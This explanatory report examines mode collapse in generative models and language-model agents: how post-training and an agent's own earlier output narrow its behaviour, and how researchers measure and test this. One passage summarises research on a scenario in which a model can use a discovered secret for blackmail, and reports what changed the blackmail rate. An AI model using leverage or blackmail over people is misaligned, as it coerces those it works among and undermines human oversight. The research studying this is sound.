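# Mode collapse in language-model agents: how a model's own earlier output makes its behaviour repetitive and narrow

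## What mode collapse means for a language model

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the output of a generative model, which produces text, images or other data. The model's outputs concentrate on a few possibilities even though others would serve as well. Researchers first used the term for image generators and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. When a language model works on a task over many steps, a similar narrowing can begin partway through, even though the model itself does not change.

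Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent edits a date-parsing function, runs the test and gets an error. It then proposes the same edit in slightly different words, and the test fails again. By the fourth round, the transcript contains four versions of the same edit. The programmer pastes the original request into a new session, and on its first attempt the agent finds that the fault is in a configuration file. The model was the same in both sessions, so the different result came either from chance, which only repeated fresh sessions could rule out, or from the different text in the model's context.

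### How a language model writes and an agent acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", while after "My favourite colour is" it is spread over a dozen words. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model's context is everything it reads before its next output: the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has already written. Its own earlier words are tokens in the sequence, just like the user's, and enter the calculation in the same way.

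The usual way to pick a token is sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw, making each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at T = 1. The probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, so the same context gives the same output. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

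An agent is a language model in a loop. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a task, executes the command or edit it writes, and appends both the action and its result to the context. Then the model writes the next action. If x is the task, aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is its result, then the history before step t is h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), and the model draws its next action from the distribution π(a | x, h). Here π is the model with fixed weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The history is empty at the first step, but fifty steps later it may be most of what the model reads, and the model wrote much of it. In the programmer's new session, the formula is the same but h is removed, so the model has a clean context.

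Greedy decoding would explain why two fresh sessions agree word for word. It doesn't explain the four fixes, because by the second round the context also contains an edit and an error message, and the model computes new probabilities from it.

### Where the name comes from

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, meaning a value or region of values more probable than its surroundings. A collection of handwritten digits has at least ten modes, one for each digit, and a good generator of digits should produce examples from all of them.

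Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A GAN has two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images.

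Nothing in the generator's objective rewards variety. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves this with an argument it credits to *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). When the discriminator D is fixed, the generator's success is the average of D(G(z)) over all inputs z. An average can't exceed its largest term, so if one image gets the highest score from D, the generator does best by turning every z into that image.

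The discriminator then learns to reject the favoured image, and the generator moves on to a different one. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* demonstrated this cycle on toy data consisting of eight clusters of points in a ring. An ordinary GAN put its output on one cluster at a time, moving around the ring as training went on, and never covered all eight at once. A generator trained against anticipated future states of the discriminator soon spread its output over the whole ring.

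According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare and partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. The tutorial also reports that GANs with a different error measure have the same problem, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that the original GAN's error measure is the cause.

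### The move to language models

The term "mode collapse" was extended to language models by analogy, since an ordinary language model has no discriminator. In November 2022, a pseudonymous researcher, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong, based on work done at the AI company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's davinci, a base model (one trained only to predict text), with text-davinci-002, which had been further trained to follow instructions. This further training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is called post-training.

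When janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer. It assigned most of the tokens an extremely high probability, often above 99%. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small excess at 42. text-davinci-002 put roughly 10% to 70% on a single number, depending on the wording of the request, and that number was usually 97, 33 or 42.

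Raising the temperature did not undo the collapse, though it should have if post-training had merely lowered the effective temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense, though it kept close to the template until the first nonsensical token. The top token was so much more probable than the rest that any temperature high enough to bring in sensible alternatives also brought in nonsensical ones. In another test, janus overwrote part of a finished answer and let the model continue from there at temperature 0. The continuation accommodated the change for a while, then in most trials returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. The post calls such endpoints attractors, a term from the study of dynamical systems.

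Informally, janus observed that when earlier text contained a pattern, text-davinci-002 often repeated it with high confidence, and that a prompt with examples that differed clearly from one another could bring some variety back. These observations about context matter more for agents than the bugs do.

The post's title originally included "due to RLHF", but this attribution was wrong. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. In a correction at the top of the post and in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by a "similar but slightly different" method on the same feedback data. A follow-up post of March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially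 cause mode-collapse*, describes the method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF. The observations of behaviour still hold, but they are no longer evidence against RLHF in particular. They don't rule it out as a cause either, and janus also relays an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that training had pushed too hard towards positive sentiment, so that it steered every story it was given to a wedding party.

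### How much variety post-training removes

Later researchers could compare checkpoints, the saved states of one model after each stage of training. Two of these stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. To measure variety, researchers commonly turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They then compute the similarity between every pair of embeddings, where 1 is the maximum.

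Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 models, which start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. On a scale where 100% is maximal diversity, the base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

The most detailed account of where diversity is lost comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, across 15 tasks. The "Think" version lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and almost nothing after that. The "Instruct" version, trained through the same stages on different data, lost 38% during SFT and another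 23% during direct preference optimization (DPO). Think and Instruct ended with 38% and 34% of the original diversity, respectively. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the stage at which diversity is lost, and note that Think learned its reasoning from only two teacher models. The comparison between Think and Instruct is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint.

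Some of this loss is a desirable result of training, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The models' vocabulary stayed as rich or grew richer, but they expressed much the same content in different words.

Why should training on human preferences narrow a model at all? Zhang and colleagues put it down to typicality bias, the tendency of people to prefer familiar text. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. If raters respond partly to quality and partly to familiarity, the reward for y is its true quality r(y) plus α·log p₀(y), where α measures the strength of the bias. RLHF maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departure from the base model. The best solution is then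 proportional to

p₀(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Answers of equal quality have the same exponential factor, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. With γ = 2, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, just as they did at a temperature of one half. Any α above zero sharpens the distribution. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

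That is good evidence for the bias, but it is less certain that the bias explains most of the collapse. The derivation describes an ideal end point of RLHF. Among equally good answers, it predicts a fall in effective temperature, which janus had found too simple an explanation for text-davinci-002. It also can't explain the large losses of diversity at SFT, a stage with no preference reward.

### How alike the answers are

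*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on how narrow the output of finished models is. The study gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and reports 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

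To put the 0.8 score in context, Jiang and colleagues mention that replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a fairer comparison in the same data, using pairs of replies to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8 simply because both replies answer the same question. An effect remained, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

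Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor for time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, and many other images appeared less often. The replies do concentrate on one image, at least for this request, which was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has yet collected a sound set of human answers to the same requests. The figures therefore show that models repeat themselves, but not whether they do so more than people would.

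Researchers also disagree about whether the lost variety is gone or only hard to reach. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and on the Tulu model after DPO it retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, against 23.8% for a direct request. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers at once. Rewording the prompt also helps, within limits. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling the models to write as a poet with startling imagery spread the replies over many more directions in embedding space but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

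By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", without changing the training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore variety, but they did not try prompts that ask for several answers. On the evidence so far, a prompt can recover some of the answers that post-training has made improbable.

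### Four kinds of collapse

All of this narrowing is in the weights, and it shows in the first reply. Model collapse, despite the similar name, happens across generations of models, when developers train a new model on the output of an older one, then a third on the output of the second, and so on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term, distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases disappear from the output, from a late stage, in which most of the variety is lost and the model confuses concepts. Other researchers have found that keeping human-made data in the training set alongside the synthetic data can prevent the decline.

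Mode collapse in one model can contribute to model collapse in later models trained on its output. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses an image generator whose output lacked variety from the start because its architecture didn't suit the data. Retraining on that output reduced the variety further.

The coding agent at the beginning fits neither description, because its weights never changed and it did well with a clean context. The literature has no settled name for what happens when a model's own earlier output narrows its behaviour within a single run, so this report uses the working label *history-driven collapse*.

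| | What changes | When | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN mode collapse | The generator's weights | During training against a discriminator | Different random inputs give similar images |
| Collapse from post-training | The language model's weights | Between the base model and the finished assistant | First replies in separate, clean contexts |
| Model collapse | The training data, and with it the weights of each new model | Over successive models | Later models lose the rare cases |
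| History-driven collapse | The context only | Within one run | Later steps, in comparison with the same task in a clean context |

Starting a new session helps only when the repetition comes from the session's history. If post-training had made the bad fix by far the model's most likely output, the programmer's new session would probably have produced it again. The two causes can also act together, since a model whose first attempts are already similar will fill its history with similar material.

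A model's own output in the context does not always narrow what it writes next. Zhang and colleagues tested a multi-turn version of their prompt, in which the model sees its earlier answers and a request for more. On questions such as "Name a US state", this version covered more of the correct answers than any other method they tried. The explicit request for something new may account for the difference, and an agent working on a failing test seldom gets such a request.

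Authors use "mode collapse" for several rows of the table and for things outside it. In *PRISM* (2026), it means that a post-trained model's output concentrates on a few familiar meanings. The follow-up to janus's post defines it by a rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy (spread) of its output distribution. Jiang and colleagues extend it to different models that give similar answers. A model can fit one definition but not another, as in the Olmo results, where wording stayed varied while meaning narrowed. The definitions also rest on different experiments. The 79% in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from separate replies to single requests, so it is evidence about weights, not about how a model behaves when its context contains four of its own failed fixes.

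## Telling collapse from chance

An agent can make the same bad edit four times in a row by chance if the model gives that edit a high probability, even when its earlier attempts have no influence. This is ordinary sampling variability, in which every draw comes from the same distribution. History-driven collapse differs in that the model's earlier draws shift the distribution.

Suppose the coding agent chooses the date-parser edit with probability 0.3 at every attempt. After it has made the edit once, the probability of three repeats in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about one run in 37. If the agent instead becomes more likely to repeat the edit each time it makes it, with the probability rising to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, the probability of the same streak is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, which is sixteen times as high.

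One streak therefore favours the second explanation by sixteen to one, but only if somebody picked the run before seeing its outcome. If a company had 10,000 runs a day that started with this edit, luck alone would produce about 270 such streaks a day, and those are the runs its users would complain about.

Chance strongly affects how agents behave. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times per setting. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Runs differed even at temperature zero, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests slightly alter the computed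 probabilities. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in one file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

Both runs depended heavily on their own earlier text, but neither is an example of collapse. Whole runs that start from the same context are draws from one fixed distribution, even though the distribution of the next action changes during each run. That distribution should change as the agent works. For example, an agent that has just found the faulty file should open it, so its choices narrow for a good reason. A run counts as collapse only when the model's own output narrows its choices while other suitable actions remain available.

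### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the number of unique outputs. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, drew 50 replies to each prompt, with and without earlier answers in the context, and counted how many differed. The count depends on the number of samples and on what qualifies as the same answer. Nam and colleagues required an exact text match, so a sample program that GPT-4.1 returned with a new comment and a slightly different last line counted as a new answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 different programs out of 50 on all five test problems, both on its own and after a user had suggested a solution. Because the count was already at its maximum, it could not show whether the variety of approaches had changed. The count also ignores how often each answer occurs. Forty-seven copies of one answer plus three others give four unique outputs, as does a nearly even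 split among four answers.

Entropy takes the shares into account. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one. Entropy works well for multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are known, but for free text somebody must first decide which replies count as the same answer. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer dominates, so an agent that chooses a bad fix 97% of the time can have the same entropy as one that chooses a good fix 97% of the time.

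For a stuck agent, the most direct measure is the repeat probability, the chance that its next action is one it has already tried. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, calculates this from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. The probability of a whole action a in context c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. Gumaan compares the failed action a× with a fixed set A that also contains the correct action and two other wrong ones:

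repeat probability = π(a× | c) / Σ π(a | c), summed over all a in A.

The division matters because a failed call usually resembles the correct one. If the history makes every similar call twice as likely, the ratio stays the same. It rises only when the failed call becomes more likely relative to the others. But a real agent can write something outside the set of four, so Gumaan also records whether greedy decoding would reproduce the failed action token for token.

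Each of these measures can mislead when researchers pool their runs. Suppose that in 100 runs, half the agents always use fix A and half always use fix B. Each run has an entropy of zero, but the pooled runs contain equal numbers of A and B and have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if every agent had switched freely between the two. In general, pooled entropy is the average entropy within runs plus the mutual information between run and action. In this example, the average entropy within runs is 0 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every agent switched freely, those values would be reversed.

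So the measurement has to be made within runs, which raises two other problems. First, short runs look narrow by chance. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, and the average entropy measured from four tosses is 0.78 bits instead of 1. Second, hidden differences between runs can look like the effect of history. For example, the A runs may have begun with a version of the software in which A was the obvious thing to try. More runs of the same kind would not rule this out, because they would show the same pattern.

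### The frozen-state test

The programmer's new session was a rough version of the right experiment, but it was only one sample. The programmer may also have undone the four edits first, which would have changed the files as well as the context.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. An experimenter stops the agent partway through a run and saves everything outside the model's context, including files, running programs and the position of any random-number generator. From this saved state, the experimenter samples many continuations under the agent's original history h and many under an altered history h′, then compares them. If the restored states are the same, a systematic difference between π(a | x, h) and π(a | x, h′) must come from the history.

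The first test for history-driven collapse is to compare the agent's behaviour with its history to its behaviour in a clean context. Suppose the agent repeats the date-parser edit in 30 of 50 continuations with its history and in 15 of 50 without it. The difference is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.095, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten continuations of each kind, the same proportions would be 6 and 3 repeats, a difference of 1.4 standard errors.

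A clean context removes the failed edits, but it also removes the error messages, the file contents and everything else the agent has learned. An agent with its full history may concentrate on one fix because an error message pointed to it. To narrow down the cause, Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to alter a history:

- Repair the errors in it, or substitute a correct history, to see whether the errors matter.
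- Attribute exactly the same text to a different source, such as the user or a tool. This tests whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself.
- Replace the content with harmless or idealised material of the same length, to see whether a long context is enough to cause the effect.
- Insert a controlled error, an outdated value or a summary where the original history had none.

Their example of the third method is an experiment by Liu and colleagues on repeated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, and raised it less in weaker models. The record stayed the same length, so length could not have caused the increase.

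Invented histories may affect a model less than real ones. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) experimented on models' written reasoning in a scenario where a model can use a discovered secret for blackmail. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the blackmail rate only a little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. If the same holds for agents, a researcher who writes fake failed edits by hand will probably underestimate the effect of real ones.

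Macar and colleagues also found that models often bring back an idea after someone has deleted it. In the coding example, an agent without its failed edits might avoid the bad fix on its next step but return to it two steps later, so the comparison should cover several steps. It should also cover many continuations, because one continuation shows only one of the things the model might have done. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations from each point they studied.

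The frozen state needs checking too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replayed them with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run could expose a fault. The copies differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved files were identical, but the snapshot had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, the copies agreed with the original run in all 24 states.

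The fault did not change the final grade in any state, and nobody has measured whether such errors alter the behaviour of a language model. A comparison of probabilities needs evidence that random events have the same distribution under both histories, though the individual events don't have to match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier study of this kind that reported a measured check of those distributions.

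Freezing the state also limits the test to measuring the effect of the text in the context, but a failed edit may have damaged the files too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in succession. Agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correctly repaired codebase, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. Clearing the context would not repair that code, so to measure the full effect of an early mistake, the experimenter has to restart from a point before it happened.

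Most published explanations of agent failure rest on weaker evidence. Typically, a person or a language model reads a finished transcript and assigns the failure to a category. The transcript may show that the agent made four similar edits, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the first three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

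### Repetition that is not collapse

Entropy should be near zero when only one answer is right, as when a model is asked for the capital of France. If the answers are equally narrow with and without the history, the frozen-state test shows that the history isn't the cause. The result is harder to interpret when the history narrows the answers to the correct one. Nam and colleagues found that models' answers also became more concentrated after the models saw correct answers, which does no harm on a question with one solution. Researchers therefore need to consider accuracy along with entropy and, where many answers are acceptable, judge whether the lost ones were worth having.

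Some tasks require repetition. An agent waiting for a long calculation may sensibly ask a server every minute whether the job has finished, because the answer may have changed. A clean context is a poor comparison here, because an agent with no record of the job might start a second one. A better comparison is an agent whose history records that the job is running but leaves out the earlier checks. If that agent also asks the server, the task explains the repetition. If the original agent keeps asking after the server has reported a permanent failure, and the agent with the shorter history stops, the earlier checks are the likely cause.

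Greedy decoding produces another kind of repetition, because the model chooses the same action whenever the context is the same, barring rounding errors. A harness can cause this by accident if it deletes a failed call to give the agent a fresh start, because that restores the context that produced the failure. Gumaan saw this happen in an agent built on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. This repetition is not history-driven collapse, because no distribution has shifted.

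Greedy output also measures real shifts poorly. With two possible actions, a rise in the probability of the bad one from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the agent from never choosing it to always choosing it, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the output unchanged. Reading the probabilities directly or sampling at a moderate temperature avoids both distortions.

Finally, an agent may repeat an action because it has lost the record of its first attempt. Many harnesses drop or summarise old steps when the context gets too long, and a failed edit can disappear. The agent then proposes the edit again for the same reasons. Its transcript looks much like that of a collapsed run, but the remedy is to restore earlier output to the context instead of removing it. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can put the missing record back at the frozen state. If the repeat probability falls, the agent needed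 the record, and if it rises, the record encourages repetition.

### Yang's model of contaminated retries

Most benchmark results contain far less information than a frozen-state test. They give the share of tasks an agent solves on its first try, called pass@1, and perhaps the share it solves within k tries, called pass@k. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) tries to infer the effect of history from these figures.

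Yang's Context-Contaminated Restart Model treats a task as a chain of T steps, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure rate per step to ε₁ for every later attempt. The steps are independent, all tasks have the same error rates, and one earlier failure does as much damage as five. A first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and a later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The agent fails overall only if the first attempt and all K − 1 retries fail, so

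P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

If failures did not affect later attempts, p₁ would equal p₀ and the formula would reduce to 1 − (1 − p₀)^K, the usual result for independent attempts.

Yang applies this to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent, a commercial coding agent that runs on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts at a uniform success rate of 76.1% would have solved 98.6% within three, so assuming independence overestimates the result by 17.4 percentage points. To match the actual figure, the chance of success would have to fall from 76.1% to 11.3% after a failed attempt (p₁ = 0.113). With T = 8, the error rate per step would be 0.034 on the first attempt and 0.239 after a failed one, about 7.1 times as high.

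The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence for contamination is thin. Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but a close fit is expected when a model adjusts one free number to match one observation. The ratio of 7.1 also depends on assuming eight steps, a number that does not come from Verdent. With one step the same data give a ratio of 3.7, and with very many steps it approaches 8.0. Yang's simulations agree with the formula, but they generate data from the model's own assumptions, so they check the algebra rather than how agents behave.

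It is unclear whether Verdent's failed attempts stayed in the context when it retried. Yang describes the retries as consecutive attempts in the same context. Verdent mentions "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say whether they shared a context, and it compares the procedure to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks".

A more basic problem is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 50%, although the formula for independent attempts at a uniform success rate predicts a pass@3 of 87.5%. Retries don't help because the agent fails only on tasks it can never solve, not because its earlier output affects later attempts. Any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k below the uniform prediction.

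Agents that start afresh each time show gaps of this kind. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six separate runs of a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of software issues. The agent solved 17.9% of them in an average run and 27.4% within three. The uniform prediction of 44.7% is 17.4 points too high, the same size as the gap Yang attributes to contamination. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues in one run and 52.9% within five independent runs, where the uniform prediction is about 88%. Yang found gaps of 37 and 35 points for two other agents with fresh retries and attributed them to uneven difficulty, which the uniform prediction does not account for.

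Differences in difficulty between issues can reproduce Verdent's figures without any contamination. Suppose the agent can't solve 18.8% of the issues at all and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt. It would then solve 76.1% of all the issues on the first try and 81.2% within three tries. This model is as crude as Yang's and fits the data equally well. A mixture of uneven difficulty and contamination would also fit.

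Some of the paper's practical advice has no independent support either. Yang proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but the proof assumes that a failed attempt raises the error rate. Another theorem covers whether to use a fixed number of calls for longer attempts or for more attempts, but it doesn't follow from the success formula. For 100 calls and a constant error rate of 0.12, the recommended split is ten attempts of ten steps. Under the formula, all ten attempts fail 3.8% of the time, while 100 attempts of one step would almost never all fail.

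The two explanations of Verdent's results predict different outcomes if the context is cleared before each retry. If Yang's model is right, the share of issues solved within three attempts would rise from 81.2% to 98.6%. If uneven difficulty is the whole explanation, the share would stay at 81.2%. Verdent's two totals fit both explanations, but retries on the same issues, half with the failed attempt in the context and half without it, could show which is right.

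## How repeated text raises the chance of more repetition

A model's token probabilities show directly how an earlier sentence affects later ones. Suppose a model writing a story produces "The door was locked," one of thousands of sentences it might have written. With that sentence in the context, if another sentence begins with "The door", the words "was locked" are more probable than they were the first time. If the model writes them again, the context holds two copies and the probability rises further. After a few repetitions, each token of the sentence may be the most probable next token, and greedy decoding will then repeat the sentence until the text reaches its length limit.

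### How researchers measured the feedback

Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to such loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that decoding methods that look for the most probable text often produce bland, repetitive writing, and gave examples in which each repetition made another more likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text, gave it a sentence repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for instance, "I love" comes just before "oranges" both times, so if the second "oranges" is more probable than the first, the earlier copy is the reason.

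Xu and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens in each set became more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it reached a ceiling. For sentences that were probable from the start, it rose faster and reached high values after only a few copies. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own greedy output.

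The effect occurs even with random words, so the repeated sentence doesn't have to make sense. The experimenters supplied all the copies, so repeated text in the context is enough to cause the effect even when the model didn't write it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's own text has a stronger effect than somebody else's.

When the same model wrote freely with greedy decoding, 14.5% of its sentences were duplicates, compared with 0.1% or less in human text. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 reduced this to 0.08%. A random draw can put a different word into a repeated sentence, after which the text no longer matches the earlier copy. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why models in an earlier study by Tianxing He and colleagues recovered from repetitive contexts when they sampled their continuations.

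### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each earlier token. The value is a list of numbers holding the information the head can pass on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head takes from that token's value.

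An induction head uses attention to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later contains the word "Michael" again. The copying takes two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a head looks from each token to the one before it. This marks "Jordan" as a token that came after "Michael".
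2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Michael" searches for a token with that mark. It finds "Jordan" and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next.

Once the model has written "Jordan", the same two steps raise the chance of whatever followed "Jordan" the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that this makes induction heads good at repeating whole sequences. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat" again, they make "sat on the mat" more likely to follow. Because the mechanism works on arbitrary sequences, it would also explain why Xu's strings of random words became easier to predict.

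Researchers have tested the role of these heads by switching them off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the pattern in an artificial token sequence from the context alone. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference.

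That is strong evidence that small models use induction heads to continue patterns, but these heads may not be the only cause of repetition. The two-step circuit comes from a two-layer model, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examined individual units that become active when text repeats. These units are in the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer besides attention. In Gemma-2B, many of them are in the same layers as the induction heads, but in a Pythia and a LLaMA model, the locations of the two groups don't clearly match. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Mahaut and Franzon that found two separate mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which is this kind of copying from context.

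### Why the effect levels off

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, which gives a simple explanation for the ceiling that Xu and colleagues observed. Suppose each copy of a sentence receives one unit of attention and the rest of the context receives ten. With n copies, the copies' share is n/(n + 10), which is 9% for one copy, 50% for ten and 91% for a hundred. A second hundred copies would add only about four percentage points.

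A real model has many heads and layers, and its attention also depends on the distance between tokens. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that the levelling off still occurs in such models. When a question is followed by N identical copies of a claim, such as a proposed answer, the model's internal state at the point where it answers approaches a fixed limit as N grows, and so do its next-token probabilities. The proof assumes an infinite context window, internal states that stay within bounds, and rotary position encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens.

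In tests on six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a thousand copies brought most layers close to their limit. In every model and dataset, at least 87% of the layers had settled with a tolerance of 10%. With a tolerance of 1%, the minimum fell to 34%, so some models were still drifting slightly. Some answers changed almost at once, some changed only after many copies, and some never changed, however often the claim appeared. Hu and colleagues predicted which would happen from an estimate of the limit, with an average accuracy of 80% to 86%.

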